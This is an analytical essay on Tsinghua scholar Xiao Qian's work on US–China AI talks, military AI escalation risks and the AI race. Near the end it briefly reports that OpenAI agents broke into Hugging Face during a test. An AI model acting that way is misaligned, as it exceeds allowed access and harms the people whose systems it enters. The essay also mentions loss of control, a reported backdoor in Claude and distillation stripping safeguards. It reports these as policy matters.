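# Xiao Qian on AI governance, military AI and US–China talks

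## Xiao Qian's career and the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI

Xiao Qian (肖茜) is a former Chinese diplomat who works on the international politics of artificial intelligence at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She is deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank, and vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). She writes mainly about military uses of AI, US–China talks on AI risks, and the United Nations' role in governing AI. China's ambassador to Australia, Xiao Qian (肖千), is a different person.

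According to *XIAO Qian*, CISS's biography of her, she worked from 2003 to 2014 in the foreign ministry and in the Chinese embassies in Russia and the United Kingdom, rising from third to first secretary. In 2015 she joined the staff of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She moved to Tsinghua in January 2019, helped to set up both CISS and I-AIIG, and also heads the university's international affairs office. According to I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*, from 2015 she also helped to build an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where she organised meetings between Chinese and American experts, so she had some years of practice in unofficial talks before she took up AI.

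Diplomats call meetings of that kind Track II talks. They bring together scholars, retired officers and former officials, and their agreements bind no government. In Track I talks, officials represent their governments and can commit them. The two tracks overlap in practice. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run Track II talks on AI since 2019, and both hosts invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, as Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*.

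Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, included Xiao in a May 2026 survey of expert opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, with the caution that such views are not government policy but help to shape the domestic debate. That seems a fair description. Her texts show what a well-connected expert can argue in public, and probably what some officials hear in private, but not what the leadership has decided. They are also one-sided. In her essay for a CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, she asks Washington to change its mindset and makes no similar request of Beijing.

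### How the talks began

Xiao recounted the history of the talks at a public webinar in January 2025, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted the eighth World Peace Forum, a security conference, which included a special session on AI and its governance. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether Chinese and American experts could hold a dialogue on AI and national security.

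Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, explained the American motive at the same event. Programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was advancing faster than expected, and politicians in both capitals had begun to talk of an arms race. Meserole feared that each country would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, with hardly any channel for explaining themselves to each other. He believed that norms on nuclear weapons had started between the two leading powers and spread from there, and he hoped that norms on AI could spread the same way.

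The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019. Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American one. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, counted three day-long meetings in the first fifteen months. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in neutral countries, or by video during the pandemic. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) records nine rounds by February 2024. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who by then headed the American team, counted eleven in January 2025. The thirteenth round was in Dubai in November 2025, and Xiao and colleagues counted fourteen in June 2026. That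 is a little over two a year, which fits Xiao and Zhu's statement that the teams kept up two meetings a year even when relations were at their lowest.

The topics of the talks have changed over that time. Xiao and Zhu write that the talks initially focused on rules for AI-enabled weapons. In Dubai, according to CISS's news report on the thirteenth round (2025), more than 30 members worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and on "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, drew more than 40 members. CISS (2026) again lists loss of control among the topics, along with misuse by non-state groups and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security.

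### Memos, games and mixed teams

Meserole recalled that the teams agreed at the outset to keep the talks private and published nothing about them for a few years. The period was somewhat shorter than he remembered, since Fu and Allen described the series in a magazine in December 2020, but the definitions the two teams compared did not appear until August 2024. Meserole thought the early privacy, along with dinners and side conversations, did much to build trust.

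In the first rounds, each side also circulated memos before the meeting. Meserole most valued those that described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand these failures and will field systems without safeguards, the Americans have a reason to hurry and cut corners on safety themselves, and the same holds in reverse. A memo in which the other side's experts describe the failures correctly removes or at least weakens that reason. But it cannot show whether the other side's military acts on what its university experts know.

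Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, wrote many of the crisis scenarios. She began with simple hypotheticals to move participants away from their prepared positions, and worded them so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. The scenarios ranged from the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon to disinformation and the use of nuclear weapons. When the two sides later met in person, Chinese and American players sat on the same team and worked through how an AI mistake in a conventional war might escalate. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences in what they chose showed what each side feared most.

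Xiao and Zhu give a more practical reason for the exercises, saying the teams had to invent cases of military AI because there were few real ones to discuss. The invented cases included autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, remembered that almost everybody insisted on keeping a human in the loop. This is somewhat encouraging, though people who volunteer for a dialogue on AI risk are probably more cautious than the commanders whose decisions they were imitating.

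### One phrase, two definitions

The teams found early on that they were using the same words in different senses. They set up a working group on terminology, which CISS and Brookings first convened, by video, in August 2023. CISS experts proposed 64 terms and Brookings experts 42, with 25 in common. At its second meeting, in September 2023, the group still planned to write a joint glossary (CISS 2023), but in the end each team wrote its own. Brookings explained in 2024 that the teams did not want a lowest common denominator and preferred to present the definitions published by each government's agencies side by side.

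Xiao and Zhu speak of "consensus on 25 terms", but the two teams often defined the same term differently, and Xiao and Zhu say that the line between autonomy and intelligence remained in dispute. "Meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates on autonomous weapons, shows that people can share a term and still mean very different things by it.

The American entry, in the glossary that Brookings (2024) published, has three components:

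- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Design, testing and training give the operators effective control over the weapon.

The Chinese entry, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), opens with a disclaimer that the term comes from scholars' papers and is not an official military term. The Chinese experts understand it to mean that humans confirm at critical points in the mission, such as when verifying the target and just before a strike, so that the decision does not rest exclusively on sensors or the weapon's own judgement.

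An officer who presses "confirm" at every stage without knowing why the system picked the target satisfies the Chinese wording but not the American one. A well-informed commander who sends a thoroughly tested weapon into a defined area, where it selects its own targets, could arguably satisfy the American wording, but not the Chinese wording, which requires someone to confirm the strike. Both governments could therefore promise meaningful human control and field quite different weapons. Neither entry states official policy. The American team took its version from a primer by two defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

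The entries on autonomous weapons differ in a similar way. The American team counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese glossary follows a government working paper that calls a system "unacceptable" only if it has all five listed features, one of which is that nobody can stop it after activation. A ban on such systems would probably not affect most weapons a military would want.

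Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said at the 2025 webinar that the aim was to map how each side's technological traditions and security culture shape its understanding, not just to agree on a wording. The exercise achieved that aim, but the differences remain. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, another participant, was still calling in September 2026 for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The glossaries have also grown. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, as CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) notes.

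### Xiao's own assessment

At the webinar, Xiao described the original Chinese aim as modest. The Chinese side wanted to open a channel, build some understanding and trust, and avoid misreadings. To pursue this aim, the teams had identified the safety and security risks of AI, compiled the glossary, and looked for some consensus on military rules covering matters such as target identification, training data and compliance with international law.

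She gave three reasons why the talks had survived. First, members on both sides thought the subject too important to drop. Second, they believed that the two countries had to avoid misunderstandings about it, and that think tanks should do preparatory work while governments were not ready to talk. Third, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had set a precedent by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after what she described as ten years of difficult discussion. She reasoned that if those five could manage it, China and the United States could try.

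These reasons do not fully explain why the AI talks survived. Most of them would apply equally to the unofficial US–China talks on nuclear strategy, which had run for some twenty years. Yet those talks broke off for a time, as Liu Chong, a member of the CISS team on AI, recounts in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Steady funding and the early personal ties that Meserole described may have mattered as much as the importance of the subject.

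Xiao also stressed the people behind the delegation. CISS had gathered a pool of between twenty and thirty experts, who met among themselves between rounds, though not all of them attended every dialogue. The list that CISS published in April 2024 includes two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, a professor of military law and the head of a laboratory on human–computer interaction, as well as "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The field hardly existed in China in 2019, and this community may be one of the more durable results of the talks.

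Xiao personally believed that the talks had met their original objectives, but she admitted that political tension had made progress difficult and somewhat limited it, and that each new set of sanctions made the next conversation harder. The success she claims is understanding and trust among the experts themselves, which outsiders have little way to check.

### Do unofficial talks help?

In July 2026, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discussed the sceptics' case in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Hass directs the China Center at Brookings, and Edelman is a former US official and a member of the American team. They recorded the podcast at a United Nations conference where Edelman had just shared a stage with Xiao. Hass said he had heard the same doubt inside and outside government, that people who hold no office are unlikely to move such questions forward.

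Edelman conceded that Track II can never claim better access than Track I, but said its members have more time. Outside experts can spend a hundred hours on one dialogue or write fifty-page studies of each element, which officials cannot do. They can also explore where policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability". He thought the talks could work without trust between Washington and Beijing because they rest on mutual interest. Neither country wants AI to draw it into an accidental war or help terrorists get biological weapons. Hass added that progress is uneven, with several meetings seeming to lead nowhere before one gets much further.

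There is some truth to this, but it makes the talks hard to judge, since any period without results can be described as preparation for a sudden advance. The best evidence that the talks had influence is the principle that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings listed it among the teams' shared understandings in the spring of 2024, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it that November. That sequence is consistent with the claim that the experts helped make the agreement possible, although Concordia AI traces it to the governments' own meeting on AI in May 2024.

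That meeting poses another problem for defenders of Track II. Hass himself called it "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. By then the Brookings and CISS teams had met nine times, and Brookings had written only weeks earlier that the official and unofficial tracks could inform one another. Whatever the experts had learned about each other's assumptions does not seem to have helped the officials at the meeting.

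Some critics worry more about harm than futility. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that experts might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally disclose a country's capabilities. A former American official who took part in a separate series of talks told DefenseScoop, in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that somebody at every meeting was surely collecting intelligence, and that this was welcome because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. That reasoning applies to safety practices that each side would like the other to copy, but not to technical details that are dangerous in anyone's hands, which participants have to leave out.

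Governments use such channels. The Wire China (2024) reported that before Biden met Xi in November 2023, Pentagon and White House officials asked a group of retired American officers to sound out their Chinese counterparts in Beijing. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in China-US Focus in June 2024 that the two governments' preferences on AI differ so widely that non-governmental talks will bring greater security benefits than official ones.

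Kyle Chan, a colleague of Hass at Brookings, emphasizes government talks. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he argues that they matter, even if they start small, because they bring a "green light from the top in China". A group of professors cannot provide that approval, and when Jiang and an American participant, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, published proposals on military AI in September 2026, AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed them.

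## Military AI and the risk that a malfunction is taken for an attack

In 2025 Brookings published an exchange in which four members of the talks discussed how China and the United States might make military AI less dangerous. Melanie Sisson opened it with a method for deciding which dangers to deal with first, and Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, each replied. Xiao's reply says very little about weapons and is mainly about distrust between the two governments. In 2026 she extended this argument by describing how one government might misread the failure of an AI system.

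### Sisson's model of a crisis

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered crisis between states into four phases:

- Initiation: a technical fault or a government's use of AI starts the trouble. The fault may be an error that engineers can identify, one that they cannot, or a signal that natural conditions have distorted. A government may disrupt or destroy another's systems on purpose, or its forces may do so by accident or without permission.
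- Action: the other state observes an AI-enabled platform doing something.
- Effect: the action harms civilians, infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
- Response: the harmed state limits the damage, engages the other military or retaliates. If it uses AI to do so, that system can fail too, and the crisis can spiral.

The other state can see what the platform did but usually not why, so a software error may look the same as an order from a general.

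Two governments cannot regulate every possible cause at once, so Sisson wants them to agree on a ranking and offers three methods. The most familiar multiplies the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. If experts cannot tell whether a failure will happen once in ten years or once in a thousand, the result may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The second method counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of platform could cause a crisis, which gives rough weights but misses whatever nobody has foreseen. The third is based on maturity, meaning how soon a technology will be ready for military use, so it depends on forecasts that need constant updating.

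States could combine any of these methods with the expected harm to civilians. Sisson sees no reason to trust one more than another, but does not think this excuses inaction. Sun prefers a mixture, in which governments deal with mature systems first and keep watching the others, because an immature technology may suddenly come into use.

### The security dilemma

Xiao praises this framework but doubts that two rivals can use it while they distrust each other so deeply. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) starts from the "security dilemma", which the American political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950. A state arms to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions, so they arm as well, and all of them end up less safe even if none wanted war. Xiao lists four elements of the dilemma: no authority above the states, mutual suspicion, competitive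 measures for self-protection, and a loss of security for everyone.

She finds all four in the competition over AI. First, no binding treaty governs the technology. (The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention binds states that ratify it but excludes national defence, so her point holds for military AI.) Second, China's industrial plans and Belt and Road investments alarmed Washington, which responded with export controls and restrictions on Chinese firms. Beijing saw these as an attempt to contain China. Third, wars and new technologies have led many states to put security ahead of cooperation. Fourth, American technology controls and exclusive alliances have not made the world safer, and she cites two international security surveys that found a widespread sense of insecurity.

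Xiao's account is lopsided. In Herz's security dilemma, each side's defences frighten the other. Xiao names several American security measures, but on the Chinese side she mentions mostly economic programmes and a general "military rise", and she says nothing about China's own military AI. The last step of her argument is also weak, because surveys that find people feel insecure cannot show that rivalry over AI is the reason.

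Qi Haotian, a contributor to the 2026 CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that the military competition is "not simply a 'security dilemma'", because both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour as well as to protect what they have. If that is right, reassurance will achieve less than Xiao hopes, because a government that wants an advantage may still pursue it after learning that its rival had no plan to attack.

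Xiao also sees the dilemma in Sisson's admission that nobody can estimate how likely a crisis is. I think this mixes up two kinds of uncertainty.

Sisson focuses on how often machines fail, and Herz on what governments intend. Even close allies would not know how often a new targeting system will fail.

### Is trust the only way forward?

From the dilemma, Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward", and she makes four proposals:

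- Both countries should stop treating AI as a zero-sum contest and begin with technical discussions, such as one on Sisson's ranking.
- They should mark the sensitive areas in which they cannot cooperate, stop enlarging them, and work together elsewhere, while keeping official channels open in a crisis.
- Their scientists should cooperate on AI safety, including malicious use and malfunctions.
- They should help developing countries to build AI capacity, and explore an international mechanism under the United Nations.

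The claim about trust is too strong. Kahl points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and limited their arsenals at the height of the Cold War. Some distrust also comes from experience, and friendlier language will not remove it. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler support talks on military AI but say that China's poor record on earlier commitments, such as a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, is a reason for vigilance.

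Xiao's later version is easier to defend. In the 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao asks for "a willingness to engage even in the absence of trust" and hopes that small practical steps will create just enough trust to manage the risks.

In her second proposal, Xiao calls the boundaries around sensitive areas "red lines", while Sun uses the phrase for military uses of AI that both countries should forbid. Nuclear command would probably be excluded from cooperation under Xiao's definition but be near the top of the agenda under Sun's. Stokes and Remler would also start there, because they consider military AI the most tractable issue between the two governments. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) likewise suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other AI issues. Xiao does not rule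 out agreement in this area. She cites the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons as a precedent, and her 2026 essay for CISS supports confidence-building measures on military AI.

### A failure that looks like an attack

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao lists several ways an AI system can go wrong by accident: a technical error, a hallucination (a false output that a model presents as fact), biased data, or an unintended interaction. The affected government may mistake the result for a coordinated attack. As Xiao writes, "What is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent." AI-enabled systems also act fast, which leaves less time to find out what happened.

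In a hypothetical example, country A lets an automated system defend its military networks and disable any computer that attacks them. Criminals break into a satellite ground station in country B and use it to attack A.

In the initiation phase, A's system identifies the ground station as the source and prepares to disable it. The system has no information that the station also carries data from B's early-warning satellites. Such overlaps are plausible. Sun notes that satellite channels can serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and Jiang warns in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that cyberattacks on ground stations could compromise nuclear command systems.

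The action takes seconds. No officer in A has chosen this target, and perhaps none knows about it yet.

As a result, B loses some of its early-warning coverage. Nobody has died, but an enemy planning a nuclear strike might well begin by blinding B's sensors, so B's officers cannot treat the loss as an ordinary fault.

In the response phase, B's leaders may believe they have only minutes, because a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. Their investigators would need much longer to trace the code to A, and tracing it would not show whether A meant to attack. The evidence of intent consists of logs and orders inside A, whose own officers may still be looking for them. If A calls to say that it was an accident, B has to consider that an attacker would say the same. Meanwhile, B's automated defences may have struck back, in which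 case A also sees an attack that it cannot explain.

Xiao's emphasis on trust is most persuasive here. B cannot check A's explanation in time, so its decision depends heavily on what it already believes about A. B can still compare the satellite data with its radar data, move its forces to safer places, or wait.

A Soviet officer did wait in 1983. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, recount how an early-warning system indicated, at its highest confidence level, that the United States had launched five missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. But Petrov had to doubt only a Soviet machine. In the invented case, the intrusion is real and comes from the rival, so B could not rule out an attack by checking its own equipment.

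### What Biden and Xi agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi addressed one part of this danger when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. A White House briefing archived by the American Presidency Project called this the first such statement by the two countries, and Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it.

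The statement covers the final decision. It does not mention AI that detects incoming missiles, AI that advises leaders, or cyberattacks on command systems. In the ground station case, all four phases could happen without either country breaking its word, because a human in B would still decide whether to launch, though possibly based on bad information.

The US rule is wider. Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that it keeps a human in the loop for "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" presumably includes at least some early warning and advice. Sun, in the CISS collection, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and thinks that AI may have benefits there. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post in July 2026 that countries broadly agreed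 on keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether. Given the US rule and Sun's view, any such agreement must be rather loose.

The experts in the unofficial (Track II) talks agreed on this principle before the presidents did, but this does not prove that they influenced the presidents. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of Track II discussions with laying the groundwork for the presidents' agreement. Stokes and Remler instead attribute Xi's agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy" between the governments.

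Liang's report shows that the American position predated Lima, so the open question is what persuaded Beijing. Only a Chinese official's testimony or an internal memo could settle that. The talks may well have made the idea familiar to Chinese officials, which would count as influence but is very hard to demonstrate.

### Can either side check?

Even a broader promise would be difficult to verify. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses, such as hacking tools, may sit in civilian as well as military networks. Within the armed forces, a drone or satellite that uses AI may look exactly like one that does not. Arms controllers could count missile silos from space, but they cannot check software that way, and an engineer could change it soon after an inspector left. Inspections thorough enough to be convincing might also reveal weaknesses or help spies,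 so governments have good reason to refuse them.

In an interview for the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Greitens raised the same difficulty about promises to keep humans in nuclear decisions. She asked whether such promises were credible or merely tactical, given how hard it is to verify any use of AI in nuclear command.

Xiao was replying to Sisson and did not address Kahl's point. She comes closest to answering it in *Beyond the AI Race*, where she proposes measures that do not require an inspector: exchanges on safety testing, exercises about system failure and misinterpretation, and ways to communicate about incidents "where attribution is uncertain". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, similarly treats the channels that the two governments have since announced as voluntary measures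 that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons.

Kahl proposes broadly similar practical steps: a shared classification of failures, notice of exercises that involve AI, and exchanges about how each military tests its systems, covering "processes (not code)". These steps might help B recognise an accident, but they would not prove that A's account was true, and Xiao offers no way to prove it. Sun comes closer, arguing that governments must be able to demonstrate human control and that crisis channels should include technical means of telling a failure from a hostile act. But Sun does not explain how a rival could trust the other side's records.

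### The 2026 red lines and China's position

In September 2026, Sisson and Jiang proposed more specific limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The table compares their red lines, as AsiaOne reported them, with the earlier statement and with a pledge Kahl suggested in 2025.

| Proposal | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning and advice; cyberattacks on command systems |
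| Kahl, 2025 | Using AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command | Interference without AI |
| Sisson, 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command or strategic infrastructure that no human initiates | The same attacks on a human's order |
| Jiang, 2026 | AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems | Attacks on those systems that a human orders |

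Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems. In the earlier policy brief, Jiang went further and suggested that the two countries explore a ban on unmanned platforms carrying nuclear weapons and commitments not to attack each other's AI systems within nuclear command.

The red lines of 2026 directly address the case of the ground station, but they would be difficult to apply. A's system did not detect that its counterattack had reached nuclear command. To prevent this, A could require human approval for every counterattack outside its own networks, which would slow its defences. Or B could tell A which computers to avoid, which would give A a list of targets.

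China's official position supports the general aim. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Jiang notes that a November 2025 white paper on arms control gave emerging fields, including AI, their own chapter for the first time. In March 2026, the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang Bin was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes the spokesperson's objection to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death".

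These statements leave a lot unresolved. "Human control" has no agreed meaning, as the two glossaries showed. At the 2025 webinar, Schneider said the American side was still waiting for China to publish policies comparable to the Pentagon's. In February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 others supported at a summit in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

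China also wants the military benefits of AI. Qi notes that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, and AsiaOne quotes the state security minister, Chen Yixin, as writing in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". Xiao told the 2025 webinar that scholars in the talks considered the governance of autonomous weapons paramount. But she does not discuss such weapons in her reply to Sisson or examine, there or in her two 2026 essays, how China's military plans fit with its calls for restraint.

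## The AI race and her proposals for official US–China talks

Xiao worries about US–China competition in AI generally, not only in military AI. Most of her 2026 articles discuss the contest over chips, models and companies, and what the two governments could usefully talk about while they compete. She objects to calling this contest a race. In August 2026, shortly before official talks resumed, she published her own list of subjects for them.

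### Three objections to the word "race"

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao calls the idea of an AI race "deeply misleading" because it hides how much the US and China still depend on each other. Supply chains, researchers and open-source software cross borders, and even the most advanced systems build on work from many places. The idea also rewards speed, so a government that wants to win will put safety second, its companies will share less about their failures, and both countries may overlook the same danger. Officials who see one side's gain as the other's loss also start to read even precautions as hostile, much as in the security dilemma.

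The point about interdependence is the weakest of these. Washington can use export controls against China because Chinese companies need chips that depend on American technology, so rivals can also use interdependence against each other.

Events have further supported the point about speed. In September 2026, several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development of the most capable systems, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, which is the reasoning Xiao warns about. But Beijing did not want to slow down either. Its foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

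### The AI Action Plan and the dispute over distillation

Xiao traces the language of an AI race to Washington. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), she argues that American policy first treated AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

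When Xiao wrote about that plan in September 2025, she emphasised its domestic politics. She saw the administration as closely aligned with the "tech right", which wants "permissionless innovation" (building without first asking regulators), "anti-woke AI" and a business culture that favours capital. This is slightly at odds with her later account, because if American technologists dislike regulation anyway, some of Washington's hurry has little to do with China, and a friendlier relationship would not remove it.

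In April 2026 Xiao wrote about distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A US House committee had published a report on Chinese AI entitled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were coordinating their response to distillation. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, she replies that distillation is a common way to make models smaller and cheaper, that its legal status is ambiguous, and that American companies have used similar methods on each other. She thinks Washington has recast a technical and commercial dispute as a matter of national security because the American lead is narrowing, and that "slowing competitors" has become as important to Washington as staying ahead.

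Xiao also worries that if a handful of American companies decide who may use the best models and on what terms, developing countries will have to accept those terms or spend years building their own. This concern is fair whether or not the accusations against Chinese companies are true. But she passes over those accusations with the phrase "whether fully substantiated or not" and does not ask whether the companies had permission to use the outputs, which is what the American developers mainly dispute. Within days of her article, the State Department had told its diplomats to raise the "extraction and distillation" of American models with foreign governments.

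### Real rivalry and real risks

Xiao concedes that no major power wants to fall behind, but she describes the race mostly as an American idea. China competes too. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, which *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) explains as a way to embed those models in infrastructure at home and abroad. In October 2026 China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, a change that officials in Washington would notice even without the misleading metaphor of a race.

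Chinese AI may also pose dangers to the United States beyond lost sales. A distilled model can reproduce some of the original's skills, such as hacking, without the original developer's monitoring of users. If the Chinese company then releases the model openly, anyone can modify it to remove any remaining safeguards. Xiao acknowledges that American officials worry about cyber operations, disinformation and military use.

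Some of this evidence is less specific to China than it looks. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that securing open models is an unsolved technical problem everywhere, and the AI Action Plan encourages American companies to release such models too. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. That incident was a reason to guard American AI against misuse, but it provided little evidence about the dangers of Chinese AI.

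Xiao proposes managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities. She admits that this is difficult, and it may be harder than she allows, because the same capability is often both an object of competition and a source of risk. For example, a model that finds software flaws better than any rival is a valuable product and also a potential weapon.

### The proposals of August 2026

Her most detailed attempt at such a separation appeared in *Foreign Policy* on 31 August. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it "remarkable" that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI. In the meantime, each had taken steps that alarmed the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Washington had restricted imports of Chinese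 humanoid robots and connected power inverters. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude.

Xiao criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's progress in AI as a threat and adding restrictions. She criticises Beijing for asking for technical discussions free of politics when it "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives", so the Americans have shaped much of the agenda. Three months earlier, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she had asked only Washington for a "shift in mindset". Her criticism of Beijing is new but mild. It concerns how China prepares for talks, and an official could accept it without giving up any substantive position.

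Xiao sorts the possible subjects into three categories, which she takes from the *International AI Safety Report*:

- **Misuse.** The governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect, voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and other measures to reduce cyber incidents. They could also work against biological misuse, terrorism, fraud and deepfakes, partly by making their systems for marking AI-generated content compatible.
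- **Malfunction.** A joint technical working group could meet regularly to compare methods of evaluation, testing before release, incident reporting and the classification of risks.
- **Systemic risks.** The two countries could cooperate on protecting children and on the effects of AI on jobs and education.

She considers misuse the most promising area for talks and systemic risks the least politically sensitive. Talks on systemic risks might produce some goodwill, but each country can protect its own children and retrain its own workers without the other's help. Such talks would also do little about the accidents that worry her most.

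She proposes that each government designate emergency contact points in its relevant agencies for those accidents. They would handle serious safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, major cyber events, failures of critical infrastructure and reports of vulnerabilities, and could later grow into a fuller crisis system.

Xiao also identifies an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups employ most of the people who best understand advanced AI, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. An official may therefore not understand a warning, and an engineer who does cannot speak for the country. She wants stronger agencies, regular links between officials and experts, and places, including in third countries, where scientists from both countries can meet without risking their future travel or careers. The Asia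 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

Xiao cites one incident as evidence for international cooperation, but it is better evidence for the value of open models. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain them. Because the model was already public, the people dealing with the incident could use it without involving Chinese officials.

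### What "misuse" covers

The English article defines the first category as "misuse by nonstate actors". The Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), defines it only as misuse of AI technology, although a later paragraph mentions malicious non-state actors. CISS marks the Chinese text as a translation for reference only, so a translator may have dropped the phrase without intending to change the meaning.

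The difference matters because governments also misuse AI. The English wording excludes hacking by Chinese or American intelligence services. Yet two of the measures Xiao lists there, the protected infrastructure and the negative lists, make sense mainly as limits on states, since criminals will not agree to them. Her measures therefore fit the Chinese heading better.

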